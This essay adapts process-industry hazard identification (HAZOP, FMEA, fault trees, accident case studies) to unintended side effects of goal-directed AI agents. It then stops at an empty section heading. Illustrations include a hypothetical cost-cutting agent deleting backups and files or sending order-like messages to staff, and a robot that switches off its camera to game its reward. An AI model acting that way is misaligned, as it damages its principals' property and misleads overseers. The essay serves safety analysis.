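# Hazard identification methods from process safety and the side effects of goal-directed AI agents

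## Side effects, hazards and the search for them before deployment

Hazard identification is the part of safety engineering in which people search for the ways a system could cause harm, before estimating how likely or serious each would be. The process industries, which make chemicals and fuels in bulk, made this search routine. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Nomenclature for Hazard and Risk Assessment in the Process Industries* (1992) dates the change to the early 1970s, when plants began to run more intensive processes with larger stocks of dangerous material, and companies could no longer rely on learning about safety from accidents. An explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, in June 1974 then brought the subject to public attention.

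In the United States, the law now requires this search. The federal regulation *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR) requires the operator of a new plant that holds such chemicals above set quantities to complete a hazard analysis and resolve its recommendations before the chemicals enter the process. A team must update the analysis at least every five years. One accepted method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the plant's drawings and asks how each part might deviate from what its designers intended.

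Developers of AI agents have a related problem. An agent that writes software or manages a company's accounts can damage something else while finishing its task, even though nobody asked for the damage and no part of the agent has failed. Could the hazard studies that engineers run on industrial plants identify such damage before deployment?

### Agents, rewards and policies

A goal-directed agent is a system that chooses its actions because of how well it expects them to achieve an objective. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through feedback on what they do, has a standard notation for this. At each step $t$ the world is in some state $s_t$. The agent observes part or all of that state and takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state, partly by chance. A reward function $R$, which the designer supplies, gives a number for what happened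 at that step: the reward. The agent's policy $\pi$ is the rule that takes it from what it observes to what it does. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected sum of rewards,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The same notation fits agents built on language models. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats the language model as the policy. The model can produce text, which doesn't change the outside world, or issue a structured command that calls a tool and may change it. The agent receives a set reward for completing the task, may receive smaller rewards for progress along the way, and receives zero reward otherwise.

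*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a language model trained only to imitate human text has no goals in this sense, because it does not prefer any outcome in the world to another, whereas a chess program prefers winning to losing. Later training on instructions and human ratings usually gives the model preferences. Even without that training, a developer can write a goal into the model's input and get the kind of text a person with that goal would write.

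Goal-directedness also comes in degrees. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what a model achieved on a task with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities. On their scale, 0 means acting at random and 1 means full use. They gave eight models small problems with toy blocks, and most fell short of 1, often because they measured the blocks too few times before building. They ran these trials in March and April 2025, when most of the models were already some months old, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The definition is still useful because it separates effort from skill, so even a weak agent can score 1. Everitt and colleagues also warn that high scores can be a danger sign, since an agent has to be strongly goal-directed before it will use unsafe means to reach a distant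 goal.

### What the objective leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a side effect. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water is in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

Suppose, for illustration, that delivering the box earns a reward of 1 and that $\gamma$ is 0.99. The straight route takes 10 steps and breaks the vase; the route around it takes 12. The straight route is then worth $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$ and the detour $0.99^{12} \approx 0.886$. Breaking the vase doesn't change the reward, so the agent takes the straight route to save two steps. A penalty of 0.05 for breaking the vase would reverse the choice, but it would protect only the vase. As Amodei and colleagues observe, the same robot could short out an electrical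 socket or damage the walls, and a designer may not be able to list and penalize every such disruption. An agent whose objective covers one aspect of a large environment is indifferent to the rest, and may do great damage there for a tiny gain on its task.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the designer's intended reward into two parts, one for the task and one for how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever the task. Designers find the first part fairly easy to write, since they built the agent for that task. The second part would have to cover everything else that could happen, and anything the designer leaves out gets a reward of zero.

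A side effect is a change that an agent makes to its surroundings but that its task did not require. Side effects need not be harmful, but Amodei and colleagues expect them to be negative on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a disturbance will tend to make things worse. That seems right for offices and homes, but knowing the average doesn't help identify which side effects to worry about.

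Reward hacking differs from side effects because the agent earns reward without doing its task. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera instead of cleaning. Damage from side effects is easy to miss partly because the agent does complete its task.

Lindner and colleagues narrow the idea further. They count only the side effects that would remain if the agent had the best possible policy for its reward function, which excludes damage from clumsiness or incomplete learning. Better training cannot remove the remaining side effects, because the fault lies in the objective. This definition is too narrow for a hazard study, which should also search for damage from incompetence, because the owner loses the vase either way.

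### Hazards and losses

The Institution of Chemical Engineers defines a hazard as a physical situation with a potential for injury or for damage to property or the environment. This definition suits a tank of chlorine better than a program that edits files. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a newer method of hazard analysis, define a hazard without requiring anything physical. They start with losses, which are outcomes the people concerned would find unacceptable, from a death to a leak of sensitive information. They then define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system.

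Here, "hazard" means a state or condition of a system that can lead to harm when circumstances are unfavourable. For example, whether a release of radioactive material from a nuclear power plant kills anyone depends on the wind and on how near the closest city is. Engineers cannot control the wind, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard. A hazard also has to be a state that the designers want to prevent. An aircraft in flight could crash, but flight is its purpose, so calling flight a hazard would give the engineers nothing to work on.

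Policy documents on AI often use "hazard" more loosely than engineers do. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, defines an AI hazard as any event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to harm, including near misses. Perset and Aranda wrote the definition for incident reporting, where events are the natural unit. A search before deployment has few events to work from, so the engineering sense fits it better.

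A side effect can be a loss, a hazard or neither. When the robot knocks over the vase, the broken vase is an immediate loss. The puddle is a hazard, which leads to a further loss only if somebody slips on it or the water reaches a socket. If the robot also nudges a chair a few centimetres, that side effect may not matter to anyone.

### Estimating, testing and penalizing

People often confuse hazard identification with risk estimation. The Institution of Chemical Engineers defines risk as the likelihood that a specified undesired event occurs within a given period or in given circumstances. Ten tonnes of a toxic liquid in a storage tank are a greater hazard than one tonne, but they pose no risk of injury if nobody lives or works within reach of a leak. In the Institution's account of a full assessment, engineers first identify the undesired events and work out how each could happen. Only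 then do they consider how far the harm would extend and how probable it is, and judge whether it is tolerable. The order matters because nobody can estimate the probability of an event that is not on the list. An event omitted from a risk estimate counts as zero, much as an outcome omitted from a reward function does.

The eCFR rule treats the inspection and testing of pumps, valves and alarms as a separate duty from hazard analysis. In a test, a team operates the equipment and records what happens, while in a hazard study it works from a description to identify what could happen. Plants clearly need the study because no one can repeatedly cause refinery explosions to learn from them. A developer can run an agent thousands of times in a copy of the system it will work on, but a hazard study is still useful because the copy contains what its builders thought to include, and a test records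 what they thought to measure. For example, a trial of the box-moving robot that records only delivery times will pass the robot that breaks the vase. Leveson and Thomas list test cases among the things a team can derive from a hazard study, which puts the study before the test. Tests also sometimes reveal problems that nobody was looking for, so neither replaces the other.

Impact regularization, a third activity, targets side effects directly by adding to the agent's objective a penalty for how much the agent changes its surroundings. Amodei and colleagues proposed such a penalty as one way to protect the vase without "manually specifying everything the robot should not disturb". In a hazard study, people instead try to list as many of those things as they can. The study by itself only informs the agent's developers, without changing the agent's behavior as the penalty does.

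### An agent that cuts a storage bill

A vase in a room is too simple an example to show what a hazard study would have to handle. Suppose a company rents disk space from a cloud provider and gives a language-model agent a single instruction, to cut the storage bill by 30%. The agent has file tools to list, copy, compress, move and delete files, and billing tools to read invoices and change the storage plan. It can also message employees and read their replies.

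The state of the agent's environment includes the files, the plan and the bill, as well as much that its tools do not show, such as which records the company must keep under a contract. The agent's actions are its tool calls and messages, and its objective is the one sentence it received. Researchers often train such agents with equally narrow rewards. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), for instance, the agent gets a plain-language description of its goal and a single reward at the end for completing the task. If the storage agent was trained this way, it was rewarded for lowering the bill regardless of how its actions affected everything else.

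The agent is hypothetical, but its possible side effects are not hard to think of. It might delete backups that no one has opened for a year. It might move files to cheaper storage that is too slow for another program that reads them every night. Or it might message the whole staff to ask them to clear out their folders, in a tone that sounds like an order from management.

The required change in the box-moving task was easy to identify because the box had to end up on the other side of the room. Reducing the bill requires changing the files or the plan, but the instruction does not specify which. Anyone studying this agent for hazards has to decide what the company meant before they can say what counts as a departure from it.

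### The argument from plants to agents

The case for using hazard studies on such an agent rests on four premises.

1. Hazard studies find unexpected interactions in plants.
2. The conditions that let them do so also hold for goal-directed agents.
3. The side effects that matter are within reach of such a search.
4. Developers can turn the findings into constraints on the agent or into tests.

Hazard studies can identify harmful side-effect pathways before deployment. A pathway is the chain from an agent's action, through the resulting state, to a loss.

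An unexpected interaction is harm that comes from how parts work together, often when each part works as its makers intended. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars brought a ferry system in Washington state to a standstill. The rental company had fitted the cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the device, so nobody could drive the cars ashore on arrival. The first premise is a claim about how often studies catch such interactions in advance, and it can be tested only against industry's record.

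The argument depends mostly on the second premise. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers, the fundamental methods of hazard identification involve considering deviations from the design intent, meaning how each part of a system is meant to behave. A plant has drawings, operating limits and people who can say what a given pipe is for, but a learned policy has no such drawing and picks its own route to the goal. Someone who accepts the second premise could still doubt the third, because a capable agent may find a route that no one on the study team would have imagined.

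The *STPA Handbook* gives a simple model for the fourth premise. The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint, so "Aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes a rule that aircraft must keep that separation, and engineers can then design for the rule and test against it. The conclusion does not strictly need this premise, since a study could find a pathway that nobody knows how to block. A developer deciding whether to release the agent still needs it, because if a warning leads to no constraint and no test, the developer can only deploy anyway or not deploy at all.

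## HAZOP and failure mode analysis

HAZOP began in 1963 at the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), where three people met three days a week for four months to review the design of a new phenol plant. They started with critical examination, a technique for finding alternatives to each feature of a design, and later switched to asking how each feature might depart from the design. H. G. Lawley described the method in a journal in 1974. ICI and the Chemical Industries Association issued the first guide to it in 1977, according to Haugen and Rausand's lecture *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has had an international standard for the method since 2001. The current edition is *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

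HAZOP practice has long varied. Lihou (1990), in *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time*, reported that study leaders had adapted ICI's method to suit other companies, using strategies that differed somewhat from those in the 1977 guide. Two studies called HAZOPs may therefore differ in thoroughness.

### How a study proceeds

A study goes through the same loop many times.

1. The team divides the plant into nodes. A node is a section such as a pipe or a vessel, small enough for someone to state clearly what it is for.
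2. The designer states the node's design intent, including the range within which it should operate.
3. The team picks a parameter of the node, such as flow, temperature, pressure, level or composition.
4. The team applies each guide word to that parameter. NO and "flow" give "no flow", which is a possible deviation from the intent.
5. For each deviation that could really happen, the team records its causes, its consequences, the safeguards already in the design and any action that someone should take.
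6. When the guide words run out, the team moves to the next parameter, and then to the next node.

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommends a team of five to eight people under a chair who is independent of the plant's operator. The team should include the engineers who designed the process and its instruments, and preferably the person who will run the plant. They work from the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows every pipe, valve, pump and sensor, and highlight each line after reviewing it. The Department advises them to focus on finding problems and leave most solutions for later, because stopping to redesign parts may keep them from reviewing the whole plant.

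The team first judges the consequences of a deviation as if the protective equipment were absent. Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*, recommend this so that the worksheet shows the worst case, then how far the existing safeguards reduce it, and then how much further the proposed action would reduce it. The actions are often requests for more work. An action item usually alerts management to a problem without prescribing the fix, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's handbook on these studies (2004).

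### The guide words

HAZOP uses seven basic guide words, plus four for timing and order. The meanings below follow Mocellin and colleagues. The examples all concern one invented instruction, to pump 500 litres of a two-solvent mixture from a tank into a vessel at 8:00.

| Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NO | No part of the intention happens | No liquid arrives |
| MORE | A quantity is too high | 700 litres arrive |
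| LESS | A quantity is too low | 300 litres arrive |
| AS WELL AS | The intention happens, and so does something else | Rainwater arrives with the mixture |
| PART OF | Only some of the intention happens | Only one of the two solvents arrives |
| REVERSE | The logical opposite happens | Liquid flows from the vessel back to the tank |
| OTHER THAN | Something different happens instead | Acid arrives |
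| EARLY | Too soon by the clock | Pumping starts at 6:00 |
| LATE | Too late by the clock | Pumping starts at 10:00 |
| BEFORE | Too soon in the sequence | Pumping starts before anyone has cleaned the vessel |
| AFTER | Too late in the sequence | Pumping starts after the heater is on |

The New South Wales guide says these prompts will explore "every conceivable way" in which operation could depart from the intention. This is true in the sense that any departure falls under OTHER THAN, but someone on the team still has to think of the specific departure, such as acid in place of the intended liquid. Mocellin and colleagues warn that the formal structure can make an analysis seem thorough without guaranteeing that the team has found all the important deviations. IEC more modestly describes the deviations as "triggering devices" for the team's imagination.

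### A reactor that needs cooling

On December 19, 2007, a chemical reactor at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, burst and exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) identifies a loss of sufficient cooling as the likely cause. The cooling system had no backup, so a single failure could disable it. The relief system could not release the pressure of a runaway reaction. ioMosaic's *Lessons In Chemical Process Safety* (2023) points out that the Board found no evidence that T2 had ever performed a HAZOP.

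The cooling of such a reactor is a common classroom exercise; the University of Oklahoma uses it in a chemical engineering design course. The physics is fairly simple. An exothermic reaction is one that releases heat. If $T$ is the temperature of the reactor's contents and $T_w$ that of the cooling water, then

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = q(T) - k\,(T - T_w),$$

where $C$ is the heat needed to warm the contents by one degree, $q(T)$ is the heat the reaction releases each second, and $k$ measures how readily heat passes into the water. The cooling term grows in proportion to the temperature difference. The reaction term grows much faster than that, because most reactions speed up steeply as they get hotter. If the water stops, $k$ falls almost to zero, and each degree of warming makes the next one come sooner. Engineers call this a runaway.

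In this invented example, the node is the pipe that brings water to the jacket, a hollow shell around the reactor. The pipe's design intent is to deliver 20 cubic metres of water an hour, at 25 °C or below, from when the reactor's contents reach 150 °C until the batch ends. Part of the worksheet might look like this.

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
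| NO flow | Control valve sticks shut | Reaction runs away; reactor bursts | High-temperature alarm; relief vent | Add a second water supply; check that the vent can handle a runaway |
| LESS flow | Scale narrows the pipe | Temperature creeps up during the batch | High-temperature alarm | Install a low-flow alarm |
| MORE flow | Control valve sticks wide open | Reactor runs cold; a distillation column on the same water main loses cooling and its pressure rises | None on this line | Calculate the effect on the column; limit what this line can draw |
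| REVERSE flow | Water main loses pressure | Jacket drains; reactor overheats | High-temperature alarm | Install a non-return valve |
| Reactor liquid AS WELL AS water | Crack in the reactor wall | Toxic liquid reaches the cooling tower | None | Test the returning water |
| Steam, OTHER THAN water | Leaking valve on the jacket's steam line | Jacket heats the reactor | High-temperature alarm | Add a second steam valve |
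| LATE flow | Operator starts the water late | Reaction outpaces the cooling | Written instruction | Start the water automatically at 150 °C |

The MORE flow row most resembles an agent's side effect. The extra water does the reactor little harm, but it is diverted from a distillation column, which is a different node. A team could easily write "not a problem" and move on. The New South Wales guide even confines the discussion of each guide word to the line under study, the vessels at its ends and the equipment in between. According to Mocellin and colleagues, one of HAZOP's weaknesses is that a team concentrating on one node may not realize that a small deviation there can significantly affect other parts of the plant.

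Teams do find some of these links. The New South Wales guide includes a shortened example study of a fictional refinery that recovers kerosene. A pump circulates hot oil from a gas furnace to a heat exchanger, which boils the kerosene in a column, and a controller adjusts the furnace's gas supply to keep the column at a set temperature. Under "low flow", the team considers a pump failure. The column cools, so the controller opens the gas valve further, and the furnace overheats dangerously because the oil no longer carries its heat away. The controller and the gas valve both work as designed. The team recommends a flow sensor that shuts off the gas.

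In that example, the pump, the column and the furnace all appear on one drawing. Under the guide's procedure, the team looks for links across a wider area by reviewing the whole drawing after finishing the separate lines, using further prompts such as start-up, breakdown, effluent and fire. These prompts are much less specific than "reverse flow", so the search is least detailed for consequences that occur furthest from their cause.

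### Why the number of questions grows

With $n$ nodes, $p$ parameters and $g$ guide words, a team that skipped nothing would ask

$$N = n \times p \times g$$

questions. One pipe with five parameters and the seven basic guide words gives 35. A medium-sized chemical plant has around 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, and a study of it takes about 40 meetings. If each piece were its own node, $N$ would be $1{,}200 \times 5 \times 7 = 42{,}000$. Forty meetings of four hours each would then leave about 14 seconds per question.

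Real teams ask far fewer questions. They group several pieces of equipment into one node, skip meaningless combinations such as REVERSE temperature, and often record only the deviations that matter. Each shortcut depends on somebody's judgment about what is safe to leave out. The number rises again when teams consider different modes of operation. Haugen and Rausand list seven that a team should consider for each node, among them start-up, emergency shutdown and reduced output, and a deviation that is harmless in one mode may be dangerous in another.

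No team can review even the pairs of deviations one by one, because the 42,000 single deviations would form about 880 million pairs. A HAZOP mostly considers one deviation at a time and relies on the people present to notice when two would be dangerous together.

### Studying a procedure

A procedure HAZOP studies the sequences of human actions that make up much of a plant's operation, rather than its pipes. The team breaks the procedure into steps, states the intention of each step and the conditions under which it should take place, and applies the guide words to both. The rest follows the ordinary method. IEC explicitly allows a step in a procedure, or even a clause in a contract, to be the part under study. Its worked examples include an emergency plan and a procedure for sounding the horn in a train yard.

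Most causes in such a study lie with people. Mocellin and colleagues mention badly written instructions, poor lighting and so many nuisance alarms that operators stop paying attention. Haugen and Rausand therefore give a second set of prompts, adapted from B. Kirwan, a specialist in human error. These include an unclear instruction, a step in the wrong place, a wrong action, incorrect information, a missing step, a step likely to fail, and interference from others working nearby.

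This variant comes closest to an agent's plan, which is also a series of steps with intentions. Suppose the agent that has to cut a company's storage bill plans to find the files that nobody has opened for a year, copy them to cheaper storage, check the copies and delete the originals. The guide words suggest several ways for the last step to go wrong:

- BEFORE: the agent deletes the originals before it has checked the copies.
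- MORE: it deletes a whole folder because most of the files in it are old.
- AS WELL AS: it also deletes the shortcuts that another program uses to find the files.
- Interference from others: an employee edits a file after the agent has copied it, and the edit disappears with the original.

All four are realistic, and a database administrator could probably add more. Researchers have also written guide words specifically for AI systems. The main difference is that plant managers approve a procedure before anyone follows it, whereas an agent often writes its plan after starting work and revises it along the way.

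### Starting from the component or from the accident

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins with the equipment. The team lists every way each component can fail, then records each failure's effect on the plant, how anyone would detect it and how the safety systems would respond. The team doesn't need to explain why a component would fail. The New South Wales guide requires the team to investigate any failure that can occur.

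In the reactor example, an FMEA would find the valve that sticks shut, just as the HAZOP did. It would be better at finding a thermometer that reads too low, which makes the controller reduce the water while the reactor is heating up and keeps any alarm that uses the same thermometer from sounding. An FMEA has a separate row for the thermometer, while a HAZOP team reaches this failure only if somebody suggests the thermometer as a cause of LESS flow.

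FMEA is weaker at finding operator errors and combinations of equipment failures. The New South Wales guide warns that it is not effective for such combinations and doesn't usually consider human operators specifically, so it would probably miss the operator who starts the water late. It also has no row for a component that works. On a hot day, the control valve may open wide because the reactor needs the water, and the column next door then loses its cooling although nothing has broken. Leveson and Thomas's newer method, STPA, targets accidents of this kind. An FMEA could have found one weakness involved in T2's accident, the lack of backup cooling, because a single failure was enough to stop the cooling. It could easily have missed the other, an inadequate relief system, because a vent that opens on time has not failed, even if it is too small.

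A fault tree works in the other direction. The analyst puts an accident at the top, such as "the reactor bursts", and traces back through the events that could cause it. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins events that must occur together. In this example, the reactor bursts if it loses its cooling AND the vent fails to relieve the pressure. It loses its cooling if the valve sticks, OR the main loses pressure, OR the operator starts the water too late.

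The tree can also carry probabilities. Suppose that in any one batch the valve sticks with probability 0.001, and that the other two causes have a probability of 0.0005 each. For rare events an OR gate roughly adds, which gives 0.002. If the vent fails one time in a hundred, and fails independently of the cooling, the AND gate multiplies:

$$0.002 \times 0.01 = 0.00002,$$

or one burst in 50,000 batches. If the vent is too small for a runaway, it fails every time, and the figure becomes one in 500. These numbers are invented, but they show how much can depend on one wrong assumption about a safeguard. Independence is another assumption that can fail. The New South Wales guide gives the example of a single input/output card, a circuit board whose failure can take out several control and information channels at once.

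The fault tree therefore handles the combinations that FMEA misses, but Mocellin and colleagues classify it as a technique for undesired events that someone has already identified. A tree for the bursting reactor has no branch for the neighbouring column, and nobody will draw a tree for the column until someone suspects it is in danger. The US federal rule on hazardous chemicals accepts all three methods. HAZOP is the most promising of them for side effects that nobody has thought of yet, because it doesn't need a broken part or a known accident to start from.

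### What HAZOP presupposes

HAZOP assumes a stated design intent, a fixed design, known physical laws that govern how a deviation propagates, and a team that knows the plant.

The guide words need a design intent to modify, since MORE has to mean more than some stated amount. Even in a plant, the intent can be hard to establish because, as Mocellin and colleagues note, the details that matter for safety are scattered across different designs and documents. The intent also has to be sound. If the designer specifies too little water for the reaction, the pipe can deliver exactly that amount and the reactor will still overheat. A sharp team may notice the error, but the guide words direct its attention to departures from the specification. IEC accordingly describes HAZOP as an enhancement to sound design, not a substitute for it. The problem is worse for the storage agent. If its plan includes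 deleting old backups and it deletes them, it has not deviated from the plan, and its one-sentence instruction gives the team little else to check the plan against.

The design also has to stay as it was when the team studied it. IEC requires the completed study to match the final design and recommends reviewing it at regular intervals. When a vessel cracked at the Flixborough plant in 1974, the operators installed a bypass pipe without fully assessing the change. The pipe leaked, and the vapour cloud exploded and killed 28 people. Even a careful study of the original plant could not have covered this pipe, because it was added later. Mocellin and colleagues see the same difficulty in university laboratories, where researchers often change their chemicals and operating conditions, and they suggest a less demanding method for such changes.

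Guide words produce deviations, but the team needs physics and chemistry to work out what a deviation leads to. For the reactor, the heat equation can predict this if $q(T)$ includes every reaction that can occur. At T2, $q(T)$ would have left one out. According to Willey (2021), as the temperature climbed, the solvent began to react in a previously unknown way, with sodium as the catalyst, and this reaction also released heat. T2 had by then made 174 batches of the product. A HAZOP team at T2 would very likely have written down "no cooling water". Without laboratory tests of the kind the Chemical Safety Board ran afterwards, it would have underestimated the consequences and might have accepted the vent as an adequate safeguard.

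Sometimes the knowledge exists but the team doesn't use it. Morton, another American chemical manufacturer, assessed the hazards of its process for making the dye Yellow 96 in 1990 and 1995. Neither assessment considered a runaway reaction, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board calls "one of the most common reactive hazards". As a result, the production kettle had too little cooling and no adequate emergency shutdown. When the reaction ran away, the blast injured nine workers.

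## How many accident causes hazard studies find

Morton's two assessments became public because its kettle exploded. A study that prevents an explosion gets no such attention, so a collection of disasters can't show how often the methods work. Testing the argument's first premise, that hazard studies find unexpected interactions in plants, requires counting what teams find and what they miss. Few people have tried. Suokas (1988) observed in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis* that critics often called such analyses incomplete, but without a sound basis, because hardly anyone had evaluated the methods scientifically. The most direct measurements still date from the 1980s.

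### Completeness and discrimination

Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, judge a hazard study mainly by two measures. Completeness is the share of the real sources of risk that the study finds. Discrimination is the share of the listed sources that prove to be real. If $R$ is the set of real risk sources and $F$ is the set on the study's list, then

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|F \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{discrimination} = \frac{|F \cap R|}{|F|}.$$

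Both matter, because a team can raise its completeness by writing down everything anyone mentions. Taylor and colleagues point out that saying something may be a threat is fairly easy, but confirming it can take considerable work.

Taylor and colleagues also give a version of completeness that weights each source of risk by its expected loss, and the result can be very different from a simple count. Suppose a plant has ten sources of risk, nine that cost an average of $1,000 a year each and one that costs $91,000. A team that finds only the nine small ones scores 90% by count and 9% by loss. Taylor and colleagues report their own results by count.

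Completeness is hard to measure because nobody has the full list $R$, which is what the study is trying to find. A prevented accident also leaves no record. If a team adds an alarm and the tank never overflows, no one learns whether it would have overflowed without the alarm. Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*, reduces the problem to asking whether the team has thought of everything and, if so, how it knows. He thinks a team using HAZOP or FMEA cannot answer these questions.

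Taylor and colleagues used three ways round the problem:

- Narrow the question until a complete list is possible. An operator can get a step wrong in only so many ways, for example, so analysts can write them all down and check how many of them another method finds.
- Compare the study with accident reports from similar plants.
- Compare the study with what happens when the plant starts running.

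The first approach leaves out everything beyond the narrowed question, and the second depends on people having reported the accidents. The third can take a very long time. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, a survey of ten oil and gas operators, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues note that about 15 years of satisfactory running would not rule out a flaw in an automatic shutdown that the plant rarely needs.

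### A distillation unit in Denmark

The unit that Taylor and colleagues studied belonged to Grindsted Products, a Danish company. It worked in batches, separating methanol, which is flammable and poisonous, from another product. Analysts from Risø National Laboratory and the company's engineers examined the design in 1980. That November, they followed the unit through commissioning, the period of checks and trial runs before normal production.

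The team began with a HAZOP, working through the unit's vessels one at a time. They then did an action error analysis, which is similar to a procedure HAZOP. In this method, an analyst team lists every step in the operating instructions, supposes that the operator does it too early, too late, in the wrong direction, on the wrong object and so on, and traces how the plant would respond. The team then went through a hazard tree, a checklist that Risø had built from about 2,000 accident reports. Finally, two people made a safety officer's checks. These analyses identified about 200 significant hazards that someone could have found from the diagrams.

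| Analysis, in order | Effort in person-hours | Share of the 200 found so far |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 25 | 35% |
| Action error analysis | 45 | 99% |
| Hazard tree | 1 to 1.5 | 99.5% |
| Safety officer's checks | 24 | 100% |

Commissioning revealed about 20 more hazards, which no one could have found from the diagrams. Counting those, the desk work had found about 90% of the hazards, and the HAZOP alone roughly a third. Discrimination was also about 90%, meaning that about one in ten of the listed hazards turned out not to matter.

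HAZOP scored low because the team held it before the operating instructions existed, so they rarely considered a valve that an operator had opened by mistake or had left open after the previous step. In a batch plant, the "normal" position of a valve changes from step to step, and a drawing doesn't show the steps. The team had chosen HAZOP partly because it gives a fairly complete analysis of a plant in steady operation, and it would probably have scored better for such a plant. The scores also depend on the order of the analyses, since action error analysis might have found many of the HAZOP's hazards if it had come first.

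The team also noticed that it had largely overlooked the purpose of the control devices during its HAZOP. The analysts did not ask why the unit had two particular valves until they followed the procedure step by step, and they then found that it needed only one. They concluded that designers should write down the purpose of every vessel, control device and operating step. The HAZOP team had started with a description of the unit's equipment but no list of its operating steps, and developers of the storage agent from the earlier example would be in much the same position.

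Some of the hazards were interactions between the unit and equipment outside it. The action error team traced the effects of an error beyond the unit and discovered that a storage tank there needed protection against a vacuum. The team missed other interactions. During commissioning, cold water entered the hot-water system and disturbed neighbouring units because somebody had installed a mixing valve the wrong way round. Several engineers had inspected the valve without noticing the mistake, because it looked correct.

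Another surprise involved an automatic stop that the team itself had asked for. It stopped the filling of a waste drum at 100 kg, as intended, but liquid left in the pipe then took the drum to 107 kg. The sensor reacted only as the weighing machine's pointer passed the 100 kg mark, so if the operator pressed the button again, nothing would stop the filling.

The most serious late discovery was that a single fault in the controller's output could open the valve at the bottom of the still and release boiling methanol. The team had found a more general form of this problem months earlier, but the action sheet was ambiguous and some partial fixes had made the matter look settled. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a team should analyse its solutions again after choosing them. The hazard had been recorded but not removed, so a measure of what a study finds can overstate how much danger it removes.

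The 90% figure is also generous because Taylor and colleagues calculated it assuming that no hazards remained to be found, although the unit had only just started up. They call their work a "Half Term Report" and say that judging it would take several years of operation. The people who did the analyses also did the counting. The comparison between methods is more reliable, because any hazard still undiscovered in 1982 would lower every method's score.

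### Checking the methods against real accidents

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and took 18 more from FACTS, an accident databank. They treated the causes in these descriptions as the real contributors to accidents, then judged which of them a team would have identified by applying four methods across the whole plant. The methods were HAZOP, action error analysis, FMEA, and the management oversight and risk tree, a chart for tracing accidents back to failings in management. Suokas and Pyy defined validity as the share of the causes that would have been identified using the methods.

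| Part of the system | Validity |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 0.66 |
| People | 0.49 |
| Management and information | 0.33 |
| Overall | 0.55 |

So the methods would have identified two thirds of the physical causes but only a third of those in management and information. Suokas and Pyy expected studies to cover management and information causes mainly in general terms. For example, a team might record that shifts communicate badly without identifying which message would be lost. The hardest causes to identify were maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process, where operators act sensibly on a mistaken belief about what the plant is doing. Suokas and Pyy called for new methods for misdiagnosis, and for plants to collect operating experience to supplement the studies from the design phase.

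The scores are judgments about what hypothetical studies would have found. Knowing how an accident happened makes its causes look easier to foresee, which probably pushes the scores up. The scores could also be too low if some of the plants had already done hazard studies, because their incident records would then contain mostly accidents that those studies had failed to identify or prevent. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so 0.55 is best read as roughly half.

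Finding half the causes could still prevent well over half the accidents, because most accidents have several causes. Primatech's *Causes of Process Safety Incidents* (2016), a consultancy's note on a statistical study of 68 investigations by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, gives an average of five contributing issues per incident. If a study had a 55% chance of finding each of five causes, and each chance were independent of the others, it would miss all five with probability

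$$0.45^5 \approx 0.018,$$

or less than 2% of the time. The real figure must be higher. A team that overlooks maintenance will overlook every cause that lies in maintenance, and finding one cause helps only if somebody removes it and the accident could not happen without it. Even so, the calculation explains how a method can be quite incomplete and still be worth using.

An earlier dissertation, Suokas's *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), evaluated HAZOP on two measures. Coverage is the share of hazards HAZOP found, out of those within its scope that several methods together identified. Validity compares HAZOP's findings with actual accident reports. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports that HAZOP scored 89% for coverage and 71% for validity. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since coverage excludes causes outside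 HAZOP's scope. Some of it may also come from hazards that all the methods miss. If nobody on site knows that a solvent can decompose, no method applied there is likely to reveal it, and if it then causes an accident, the omission lowers HAZOP's validity score but not its coverage score.

### Whether two teams find the same hazards

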